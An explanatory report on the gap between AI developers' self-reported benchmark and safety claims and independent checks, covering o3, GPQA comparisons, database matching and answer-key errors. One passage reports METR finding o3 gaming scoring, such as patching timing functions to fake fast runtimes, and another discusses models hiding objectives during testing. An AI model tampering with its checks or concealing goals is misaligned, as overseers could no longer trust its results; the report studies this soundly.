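# Measuring the gap between AI developers' self-reported safety claims and independent verification

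## What is being compared when a developer's safety claim is checked?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish most of the evidence about them. When a developer releases a model, it usually issues a *system card*, a document that reports the model's test results and the company's assessment of its safety. Outside organizations test many of the same models, including nonprofits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and their findings do not always match the developer's. A *self-report* is a result that a company publishes about its own model, while an *independent result* comes from someone who did not build the model and does not answer to its developer. Researchers compare the two to learn whether self-reports tend to favor the developer, and whether anyone can estimate that bias well enough to correct for it.

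### The o3 case

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, while every other available model scored below 2%. He said o3 got this score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use a lot of computing power while answering. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and when Epoch ran the released model on FrontierMath, it scored around 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* described the model as doing worse than OpenAI had stated, and a news report in BusinessGhana said the discrepancy raised questions about OpenAI's transparency.

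Epoch gave three possible innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power, a stronger *harness* (the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory, prompts and budget), or a different set of problems. FrontierMath had grown from 180 problems in November 2024 to 290 in February 2025. A fourth explanation is that OpenAI tested a different version of the model.

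The change of model has the best support. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a test of abstract reasoning called ARC-AGI, tested both versions of o3. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December version scored 76%, or 88% with the compute limits lifted, while the released version scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less computing power available to it. Because ARC Prize tested both versions, self-reporting cannot explain the drop of 23 to 35 points. Part of the drop may not reflect lost ability, since OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the test's public training set, and ARC Prize counted seven of the released model's 100 answers as wrong because the model never returned them. Computing power also mattered, but according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI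 o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the 88% run used roughly 172 times as much compute as the 76% run.

The change of problems explains less of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set contained the earlier one and the model failed every added problem, those 45 would still make up 15.5% of 290, above the observed 10%. Chance does not account for the difference either. If the problems are treated as a random draw, the difference between 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290 has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and the observed difference is four times that. The only basis for attributing part of the gap to the harness is Epoch's conjecture.

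Together, these changes could plausibly account for all 15 points. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure next to the 25%, which matched Epoch's. The discrepancy is therefore large only if the higher figure is taken as OpenAI's claim. OpenAI can still be criticized, more narrowly, for leading with a score that users of the released model could not reproduce.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so both o3 scores come from a version with many faulty items. OpenAI had also paid for the test, but this became public only when o3 was announced, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and could see the solutions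 to all but a planned holdout of 50. Epoch was therefore only partly independent of OpenAI, although it was free to publish whatever it found and its o3 score was unfavorable to OpenAI.

### What developers claim

A FrontierMath score is only one kind of claim a developer makes about a model. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini contains four kinds, and an outsider's disagreement would mean something different for each.

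| Kind of claim | Example from the o3 system card | What a disagreement looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges, given 12 attempts at each | Two numbers that differ |
| Safety test result | o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people | Two numbers that differ, where the lower one looks better |
| Threshold judgement | o3 does not reach the "High" risk level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A yes against a no |
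| Process claim | METR examined earlier versions of the models over 15 days | A record that confirms or contradicts the statement |

Safety test results cover how often a model refuses harmful requests, invents facts or cheats on a task. Developers sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, reported that o3 hallucinated when answering questions about people at twice the 16% rate of its predecessor, o1.

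A threshold judgement draws on many such numbers, the company's definition of the threshold, and the opinion of the people who decide. OpenAI placed o3 below its "High" threshold for biology, but wrote in the same document that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have met that threshold. Two competent panels could disagree about that evidence. A single analytical choice can also change the result, as in an earlier OpenAI experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, which Lawrence Chan described in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). OpenAI divided the task into five stages, applied a statistical correction suited to five separate hypotheses, and reported no significant effect. Chan objected that the stages were parts of a single task, and that adding them together gave a significant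 effect.

Process claims describe what the company did. OpenAI states that it ran evaluations throughout training, repeated the automated ones on the launch candidates, and tried several methods of *elicitation*, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Someone with access only to the finished model cannot confirm any of this.

### How outsiders check

When an outside evaluator re-runs a developer's test, as Epoch did with o3, its score is directly comparable to the developer's. The comparison can show that the developer's score is wrong or depends on settings no customer has. But the re-run has the same defects as the original test, so if the answer key is wrong, both parties can agree on a wrong score.

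Running a different test provides new evidence but not a direct comparison with the developer's result. Before o3's release, the security company Pattern Labs tested the model on the company's own hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The tasks differ from those behind OpenAI's 59%, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the results support the threshold judgement because Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A different test can also reveal behavior that the developer's own tests did not target. METR found that o3 tried to game the scoring in roughly 1% of all task attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of one exercise, which asked for faster graphics-processor code, the model successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by patching the timing functions so that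 they recorded an implausibly short runtime. The system card presents METR's findings in OpenAI's summary, so a careful comparison has to use METR's own report.

An audit with inside access goes beyond the model to the company's records and staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of it:

- At the lowest level, auditors spend weeks or a few months with access to several versions of a model and a limited set of internal documents, and take the company's statements largely at face value.
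- At the next, they spend months or longer, read samples of the testing logs, interview staff and reproduce some of the company's internal evaluations, which lets them detect cherry-picked results.
- A third level involves years of work with full access, including to the model's internals, and should detect most concealment.
- The highest is continuous verification, built to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive.

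In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only the lowest level could be achieved immediately, and they said most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Of the three kinds of check, only an audit can settle most process claims, so those claims mostly went unchecked.

Some safety claims cannot be verified by re-running the developer's tests or by running new ones. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioral tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on bias and robustness, but cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. Agreement between developer and outsider on such claims is therefore weak evidence, because the same concealment could mislead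 both. Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine the model's internal workings as well, but concede that the methods are not yet mature enough to verify these claims on their own.

### The reporting gap

For claims that come as numbers, the *reporting gap* is the self-reported value minus the independent value for the same model, signed so that a positive number flatters the developer:

gap = s × (self-reported value − independent value)

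Here s is +1 where a higher value looks better and −1 where a lower one does. If a developer reports a hallucination rate of 33% and an outsider measures 40%, the plain difference is −7 points, but the reporting gap is +7 points because s is −1. A lower score can also look better on tests of dangerous capabilities.

*dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on an alternative design for language models, re-scored several rival models. This provides real examples of *matched pairs*, in which a developer and an independent party score the same model on the same test. Dream-7B's developers published a score of 57.9 on the coding test HumanEval, and the re-run gave 44.5, a gap of +13.4 points. *dQwen3.5* attributes this gap to choices about how the model generates its answers and how the test software processes them. LLaDA-8B's published score on the mathematics test GSM8K was 70.3, and the re-run gave 71.3,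 a gap of −1.0. The median gap across the paper's comparisons, ignoring sign, was about two points. The o3 case is not a matched pair because both the model and the problem set had changed.

Even a matched pair contains noise. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter reported running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with various prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Such noise raises the gap as often as it lowers it, so averaging over more claims reduces the noise. *Reporting bias* is the part of the gap that averaging does not remove. The gap on claim i is b + eᵢ, where b is the bias and the errors eᵢ average to zero.

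A single gap between the two scores is weak evidence of bias. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap has a standard deviation of about 4.2. With a true bias of 2 points, it would take about 18 matched pairs for the expected average gap to be two standard errors from zero. With a bias of 1 point, it would take about 72. More pairs are needed in practice, because gaps that share a developer or a harness are not independent.

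A developer's results can be biased even if none of its statements are false. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reason to present their systems favorably and may disclose selectively. A developer also knows its own model well and can put more effort into elicitation than an outside evaluator can. Epoch found that switching the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Few developers control for this difference when they publish comparisons with rival models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used language models to code 40 release reports for open-weight models and found 8 that re-ran the competing models under one setup.

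Problems in the independent test can also contribute to the gap. When Epoch tested open models through commercial hosting services, some services returned errors, empty responses or truncated answers, and Epoch scored errors as failures in that experiment. Such faults lower the independent score and push the gap upward, in the direction that suggests the developer exaggerated. Averaging over more models does not remove them, so a positive reporting bias does not by itself show who caused it.

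A difference between two scores, whatever its size, cannot show that a company intended to deceive, because that depends on what the company knew. Chen named the compute setting when he announced the o3 score, so a charge of lying is hard to sustain, however misleading the headline number was. Chan thought outright fraud rare and cautioned that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, since even experts find it hard to know how well a model performs. Brundage and colleagues borrow the auditors' distinction between error and fraud. They expect audits at their two lower levels to find some errors but to be less likely to find fraud.

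### Corrected reports as evidence

In finance, some evidence of error does not depend on an outsider's measurement. A *financial restatement* is a company's corrected version of accounts it has already published, which it issues because the earlier version contained a material error, one large enough to matter to an investor. If a company reported a profit of $100 million and later restates it as $80 million, readers can see the size and direction of the error without arguing over harnesses or problem sets, and the company has conceded that the first figure was wrong. Researchers use restatements because they can collect them across many companies and years and study what the companies that got their accounts wrong had in common. A restatement need not imply fraud, since some follow from a misread accounting rule. Restatements also exist only where somebody found the error and the company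 published the correction, so the companies without one include both those whose accounts were right and those whose mistakes nobody caught.

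## How large is the gap when both sides run the same test?

Many tests are public, so anyone with access to a model can check the developer's score by running the same test. When researchers have done this across several developers, the self-reported scores have been higher on average, by about one point in one comparison and five points in another. Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers matched the scores, and neither average alone shows whether the developers' scores are too high or the outsiders' too low.

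### Eight developers on one science test

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. For each of eight developers, it chose the best-performing model it had run itself and looked up the developer's reported score in the release paper, blog post or model page.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
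|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch tested whether the gap was larger than chance would produce, given the standard error of Epoch's own score. No gap was close to statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.32), and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had inflated scores by asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

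Eight separate tests with no significant gap are weak evidence that developers don't overstate their scores. A gap has to be about twice the standard error to count as significant, so OpenAI could have overstated GPT-5's score by 4 points, or Anthropic could have overstated Opus 4.1's by 6, without Epoch's test showing a significant gap. If every developer had overstated its score by 2 points, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the eight tests showed a significant gap.

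The eight gaps add up to +5.3 points, so their mean is +0.66. The standard error of that mean is 0.96, which is the square root of the sum of Epoch's eight squared standard errors, divided by eight. The 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +2.5 points, so the data are compatible with a bias of 2 points but not 5.

The Mistral row does not belong in the average because Mistral had not published a GPQA score for that model. Epoch instead used a figure from a third-party evaluator that the company had endorsed. Without that row, six of the seven remaining gaps are positive and the mean rises to +1.14 points.

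Epoch's standard errors are probably also too large for judging the gap. A model's score on 198 questions varies because the model may answer the same question differently on another run, and because a different set of 198 questions might have suited it better or worse. The developer and Epoch used the same questions, so a favorable set raises both scores equally, and only the run-to-run variation affects the gap.

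Suppose a model always gets 150 of a test's 198 questions right, always gets 18 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 30. Its expected score is 83.3%. The usual formula for a random sample of questions, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of 2.6 points, but the model's scores on repeated runs of the same 198 questions have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

Epoch's figures look like the larger kind. For Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they match the sampling formula to within about a tenth of a point. For the other five models they are somewhat smaller, as expected if Epoch averaged several runs but still included the error from sampling questions. Epoch's method also errs in the opposite direction by treating the developer's score as exact, although that score has run-to-run noise too.

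Estimating the standard error from the scatter of the gaps avoids both problems, because the scatter reflects the actual noise. The eight gaps have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which implies a standard error of 0.58 for their mean, well below 0.96. For the seven genuine self-reports, the standard error is 0.38 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.1 points. This suggests a small positive gap that Epoch's model-by-model tests were too weak to detect. The evidence is thin, because it comes from seven models on one test, and with Mistral included the interval runs from −0.7 to 2.0, which includes zero.

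### 194 pairs from public databases

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) covers many more models and tests. Sam Donahue did this work as a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research program, mainly to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. This raised the question of whether self-reported scores could be trusted for that comparison.

Donahue combined three public databases, described in SPAR's *How We Built This*, and ran no new tests. LLM Stats, which collects scores from developers' papers and announcements, supplied 2,315 self-reported scores. Artificial Analysis, which tests models itself under a standard setup, supplied 5,031. Another 353 came from Epoch's database, which mixes developers' figures with external ones. Most scores had no counterpart from the other side, which left 194 matched pairs. Only 15 benchmarks had enough overlap for cross-checking.

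The project's front page, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), reports a mean gap of +5.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. Donahue calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data with replacement and recording how much the mean varies between samples. The interval is well above zero and excludes the average gap from Epoch's GPQA comparison.

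Donahue found no significant difference in bias between American and Chinese developers. The project's front page gives a p-value of 0.29, 447 models and 291 benchmarks, while the project description gives 0.13, 449 and 350. Neither p-value is significant, but that does not show that the two groups have the same bias. Showing that would require a confidence interval for the difference between them that is narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters.

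The matching is the weakest part of the project. The same model often appears under different names, such as "GPT-5 (high)" in one database and "gpt-5-high" in another, so Donahue used a language model to group the names and rate its confidence in each group. When its confidence was below 0.85, the language model repeated the task three times with increasing randomness, and Donahue accepted the match only if all three runs agreed. Benchmark names went through the same process. Each pair then had to pass checks that the model, the benchmark version and the test method were the same on both sides. Where the databases did not record the method, a language model judged that too.

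Donahue also audited the project's methods and listed 27 problems. The serious ones include a tendency to select reasoning variants of models, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary cutoffs for outliers. The preference for reasoning variants could have a large effect, because many models come in one version that reasons at length and another that answers immediately. If the published score of the first is paired with an independent score for the second, the result is a large positive gap even when the developer exaggerated nothing.

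If Donahue resampled the pairs one at a time, the interval's width of 3.04 points implies a standard error of about 0.78. With 194 pairs, the gaps would then have a standard deviation of about 11 points, versus 1.6 in Epoch's comparison. Run-to-run noise can reach 11 points on a test with a few dozen questions, but not on one with hundreds. Many of the pairs must therefore differ in something besides chance, such as the model variant, the prompt or the tools.

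The interval is probably also too narrow, because gaps from the same developer tend to be similar. If, for example, the pairs came from 20 developers and the gaps within each developer had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and the interval would run from roughly 2.5 to 7.5. The mean would still be clearly above zero, so clustering by developer is unlikely to explain the result on its own.

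### How often two parties report the same score

Donahue lost most of the data at the matching stage because two parties rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) merged published results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions into one record. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They covered 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% of which had results from only one party.

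Overlap between developers and third parties is rarer still. Reuel and colleagues identified 180 combinations reported by both, or 0.4% of the total. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of academic knowledge, only 12 of 401 models had both kinds of score. Agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, had the highest share of developer-only results, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

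Developers' self-reported scores are sparse too. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about a tenth of the more than 52,000 possible combinations. For one check, they removed 38 benchmarks on which developers' testing protocols conflicted, so even two self-reported scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

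Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had published the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9%), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the measure's full range, which they counted as a disagreement. On a test scored from 0 to 100, that is a gap of more than 5 points.

They also report a divergence rate of 7.2%, which has a different denominator from the 51.9% rate. About 900 combinations of model and benchmark have more than one reporting party, and 7.2% of those, or about 65, contain a divergent score. But the 900 include combinations whose scores can't be compared, for example because one party gives overall accuracy and the other gives accuracy on a subset. Most of the 900 must be like this, since only 181 comparable groups exist. Even if every group came from a different combination, the 65 divergent combinations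 would make up 36% of the comparable ones. The 7.2% figure therefore makes published scores look far more consistent than they are.

Neither percentage measures reporting bias. The divergence doesn't show which score was higher, so a developer that understated its score would count the same as one that overstated it. Both scores may also come from organizations other than the developer. In one of the paper's examples, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but neither built the model. Llama 3.2 is also a family of models of different sizes, so the two scores may be for different models.

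Name-matching errors could account for some of the divergence. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of their automatic matches by hand, 98.3% of model names were right, but only 86.7% of measure names and 77.4% of benchmark names were. The 5% threshold also doesn't allow for chance. On a 30-question test, a difference of two correct answers changes the score by 6.7 points, enough to count as a disagreement.

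### Why the two averages differ

Epoch's mean gap is about 1 point and Donahue's is 5, and three differences between the projects could explain this.

Mismatched settings probably explain much of the difference. Epoch compared seven or eight pairs by hand, on a test it had run itself, while Donahue relied on databases that often omit the settings. Among the 180 combinations that both sides had reported, the developers' entries in Reuel and colleagues' record contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model used and how long its answers could be. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. With so few settings recorded, it is hard to check whether both sides ran the test the same way.

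A minority of badly matched pairs would be enough to produce Donahue's mean gap of 5 points. If three quarters of the pairs had an average gap of 1 point, the remaining quarter would need to average 17. The distribution's long tail of large positive gaps fits this account, and so does one of Donahue's examples, in which the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. SPAR presents this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average bias, although the average is 25 times larger.

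The type of test matters too. A model answers a GPQA question by choosing from a few options, which leaves the tester few decisions. On a test where the model writes software or uses tools, the harness can change the score by more than 10 points. Epoch's comparison therefore doesn't cover the tests on which developers' and outsiders' results can differ most, and some of Donahue's extra 4 points may be a real gap on such tests. Restricting Donahue's data to GPQA Diamond would help separate the two explanations. If the mean gap fell to about 1 point, the choice of tests would explain most of the difference. If it stayed near 5, the matching would be the more likely cause.

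Finally, the two projects selected different models. Epoch chose each developer's best model, which outsiders are most likely to re-test, so the developer has good reason to be careful with its score. Donahue included any model with scores from both sides. Neither sample includes models that no outsider tested, and the bias could be larger for those because nobody was likely to catch it.

For a leading model on a question-and-answer test, the best estimate is a gap of 0 to 2 points. Donahue's 5-point figure is a fair measure of how far developers' published scores exceed the independent ones in public databases, but a poor estimate of how much developers exaggerate, because an unknown share of it comes from pairs of scores that aren't really comparable.

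### What an average gap estimates

Even with perfect matching, the average gap would not measure the developer's bias alone. A simple model makes the problem precise. Let T be the true score, b the developer's systematic error and c the evaluator's, and let u and v be random errors that average to zero:

developer's score = T + b + u

evaluator's score = T + c + v

Subtracting the second line from the first removes T:

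gap = (b − c) + (u − v)

Over many pairs, the random errors average out, leaving b − c. Estimating this difference doesn't require knowing the true score, but it can't separate b from c. A mean gap of 2 points could mean that developers overstate their scores by 2 points (b = 2, c = 0), that evaluators understate them by 2 (b = 0, c = −2), or that developers overstate them by 5 and evaluators by 3 (b = 5, c = 3). More pairs narrow the interval around b − c but don't show which case is true.

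The data look the same whether an evaluator fails to elicit a model's full capability or a developer exaggerates it. Epoch acknowledges that its comparison would not capture systematic errors in its own tests.

The values of b and c also depend on the definition of "true score". It could be the best score anyone can get from the model, which is what matters when the question is whether the model is dangerous. An evaluator with a weak harness then has a negative c. It could instead be the score an ordinary customer would get, in which case a developer with an elaborate private harness has a positive b. Changing the definition moves b and c by the same amount, so the gap stays the same but the share attributed to each side changes.

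Comparisons between developers are more reliable. If an evaluator understates every model's score by the same amount, c cancels when one developer's average gap is subtracted from another's. Donahue's comparison of American and Chinese developers has this advantage, unless the evaluator's error depends on the type of model. Many Chinese developers release open models, which outsiders often run through commercial hosting services, and faults in those services would make the Chinese developers' gaps look too large.

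Comparing two evaluators' scores for the same model shows how their errors differ, but the scores could both be too low by the same amount, so adding evaluators does not solve the problem by itself. It helps if an outsider runs the test twice, once with the developer's setup and once with its own. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 80%, and an outsider gets 79% with the developer's harness and settings and 74% with its own. Of the 6-point gap, 1 point is what the outsider could not reproduce, and 5 points come from the setup. Only the 1 point bears on whether the developer reported its result accurately. The other 5 raise the question of which setup readers should care about. This method requires the developer to publish its setup, and the missing settings in Reuel and colleagues' record suggest that outsiders often don't have one to copy.

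### When the test itself is wrong

The model so far assumes that the test is sound. If it isn't, both scores contain another error, q, which comes from the test:

developer's score = T + q + b + u

evaluator's score = T + q + c + v

The gap is still (b − c) + (u − v), because q cancels, so no number of matched pairs will reveal an error in the test. The gap also stays the same if a developer trained its model on the test questions, because the model then does better than it should for everyone who tests it. Donahue lists this among the things the project cannot detect.

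Tests can contain many errors. FrontierMath, the mathematics test from the o3 case, consists of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on June 12. Of the original 350 problems, it had corrected 135 and removed 12, a total of 42%. The hardest tier had a similar share of errors, with 12 of its 50 research-level problems corrected and 7 removed.

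Errors can come from the grading software as well as from the problems and their answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found in January 2026 that its software had mishandled one of the hardest problems. It re-graded the models' earlier solutions and found that GPT-5.2 Pro was among the models that had solved the problem. In a set of about 50 problems, one problem is worth 2 points, as much as the bias that Epoch's GPQA comparison could not rule out.

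A December 2026 study found a lower error rate in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects whose scores developers have reported for years. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had covered 34 of these, and Yue and Vance examined the other 35. They could not resolve six. The key was wrong on the remaining 63 of the 69, and the models' shared answer was right on 61 of those.

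Those 61 questions lowered each model's score by 1.1 points. Developers and outside evaluators who used the original answer key would all have made the same mistake, so it would not appear in the gap between their scores.

Looking for keys that all 12 models disagreed with also misses many faulty ones. It would have found only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among the study's questions. Yue and Vance found 29 more errors, so at least 114 of the 5,406 keys were wrong, and a model that answered every question correctly would have scored at most about 98%.

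Agreement among models also does not prove that an answer key is wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a test with questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the items. The models unanimously rejected the key on 134 questions, which the study therefore treats as candidates for review. Yue and Vance's result is more convincing because it rests on expert judgement of each disputed question.

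Faulty answer keys often affect all models about equally, which leaves rankings intact. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, one AI model checked 612 answer keys. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined each one the model flagged. They rejected 125 keys. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 tested models by two to three points and changed the order only between two models that had been tied.

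The effect can also vary widely between models. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before a revision and second from the top afterwards. Comparing DeepSeek's own score with an outsider's on the old version would not have revealed the problem, since both would have been too low. A reader comparing DeepSeek-R1 with its rivals on that version would have drawn the wrong conclusion even if every developer had reported its score accurately.

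Corrections to a test complicate matched pairs, because q cancels only if both sides use the same version. A developer's published score on the original FrontierMath and Epoch's score on the corrected version differ partly because the problems changed. A database that files both under "FrontierMath" would record that difference as a reporting gap. If the correction raised scores, a developer that reported accurately would appear to have understated its result, and an exaggeration as large as the increase would be hidden.

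## How much of the gap comes from what developers choose to report?

A developer can give too favorable a picture of its model even if every score it publishes is reproducible. A matched pair of developer and outside scores exists only for tests the developer chose to publish, and the developer also chose the harness, the prompt and the version of the model. If an outsider copies those choices and gets the same score, the reporting gap is zero, even if the choices raised the score.

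*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can inflate reported results. Many are choices about what to report, which the paper calls cherrypicking. When Google launched Gemini, for example, it scored the model on a mathematics test by taking the most common of 32 answers to each question, then compared the result with a GPT-4 Turbo score that did not use this method. Both scores could be correct. The paper shows that such practices exist but does not estimate how common they are.

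### DeepSeek V4 on two sets of tests

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To rule out faults in its own setup, CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA Diamond, the science test from Epoch's comparison.

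According to DeepSeek's results, V4 was about as capable overall as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But CAISI (2026) found in its own tests that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI combined its tests with an *item-response model*, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are AI models and the questions are test tasks. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

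p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then rescaled ability so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To measure the lag in months, CAISI plotted the leading models' abilities against their release dates and fitted a trend line for each country.

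The individual scores show where V4 fell behind.

| Domain | Test | DeepSeek V4 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | −17 |
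| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | +1 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | +2 |

Three tests account for nearly all the difference: the hacking challenges, PortBench (which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language) and ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by an average of 16 points on these three and led by 0.7 points on the other six. DeepSeek's report did not feature any of the three.

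The same table shows how much a developer can gain by choosing which results to publish. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 4.8 points over all nine tests but leads by 1.8 over its five best. Publishing only those five would improve V4's apparent standing by 6.6 points without changing any score. That is several times the gap of 0 to 2 points between developers' and outsiders' scores for leading models on question-and-answer tests.

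This does not show that DeepSeek chose its tests by their results. It could not have reported results on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Developers also tend to report the tests their rivals report, so that readers can compare models. Or DeepSeek may have trained V4 with well-known tests in mind, which would raise its scores on those tests more than its general ability. CAISI's data can't separate these explanations. In each case, a reader of DeepSeek's report would have placed V4 closer to the frontier than the wider set of tests supports.

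Outsiders cannot fully check CAISI's result. CAISI has not published PortBench's tasks or a detailed description of the test. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also private, although ARC Prize, which owns them, could repeat the run. CAISI gave V4 only some of the hacking challenges and used the item-response model to estimate the rest of the score. The three tests that put V4 behind are therefore the hardest ones for DeepSeek to dispute. Keeping tests private prevents developers from training on the questions, but it also means readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare.

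CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. That rules out one kind of cherrypicking, but a set of tests fixed in advance can still suit some models better than others. CAISI also gives each of the five domains equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each in the table. The three tests on which V4 did badly are a third of the table but would carry half the weight. Weighting the nine differences this way increases V4's average deficit from 4.8 points to 7.7. The estimate of an eight-month lag therefore depends on CAISI's choices, although any weighting that gives those three tests a substantial share would put V4 behind Opus 4.6.

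### One model, two harnesses

The choice of harness can matter even more than the choice of tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks.

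The two harnesses differ in how much information they keep between actions. OpenAI's models reason privately before each action. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down, while the adapter also keeps the private reasoning and condenses old parts of the conversation when it gets too long. These features affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With the adapter and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

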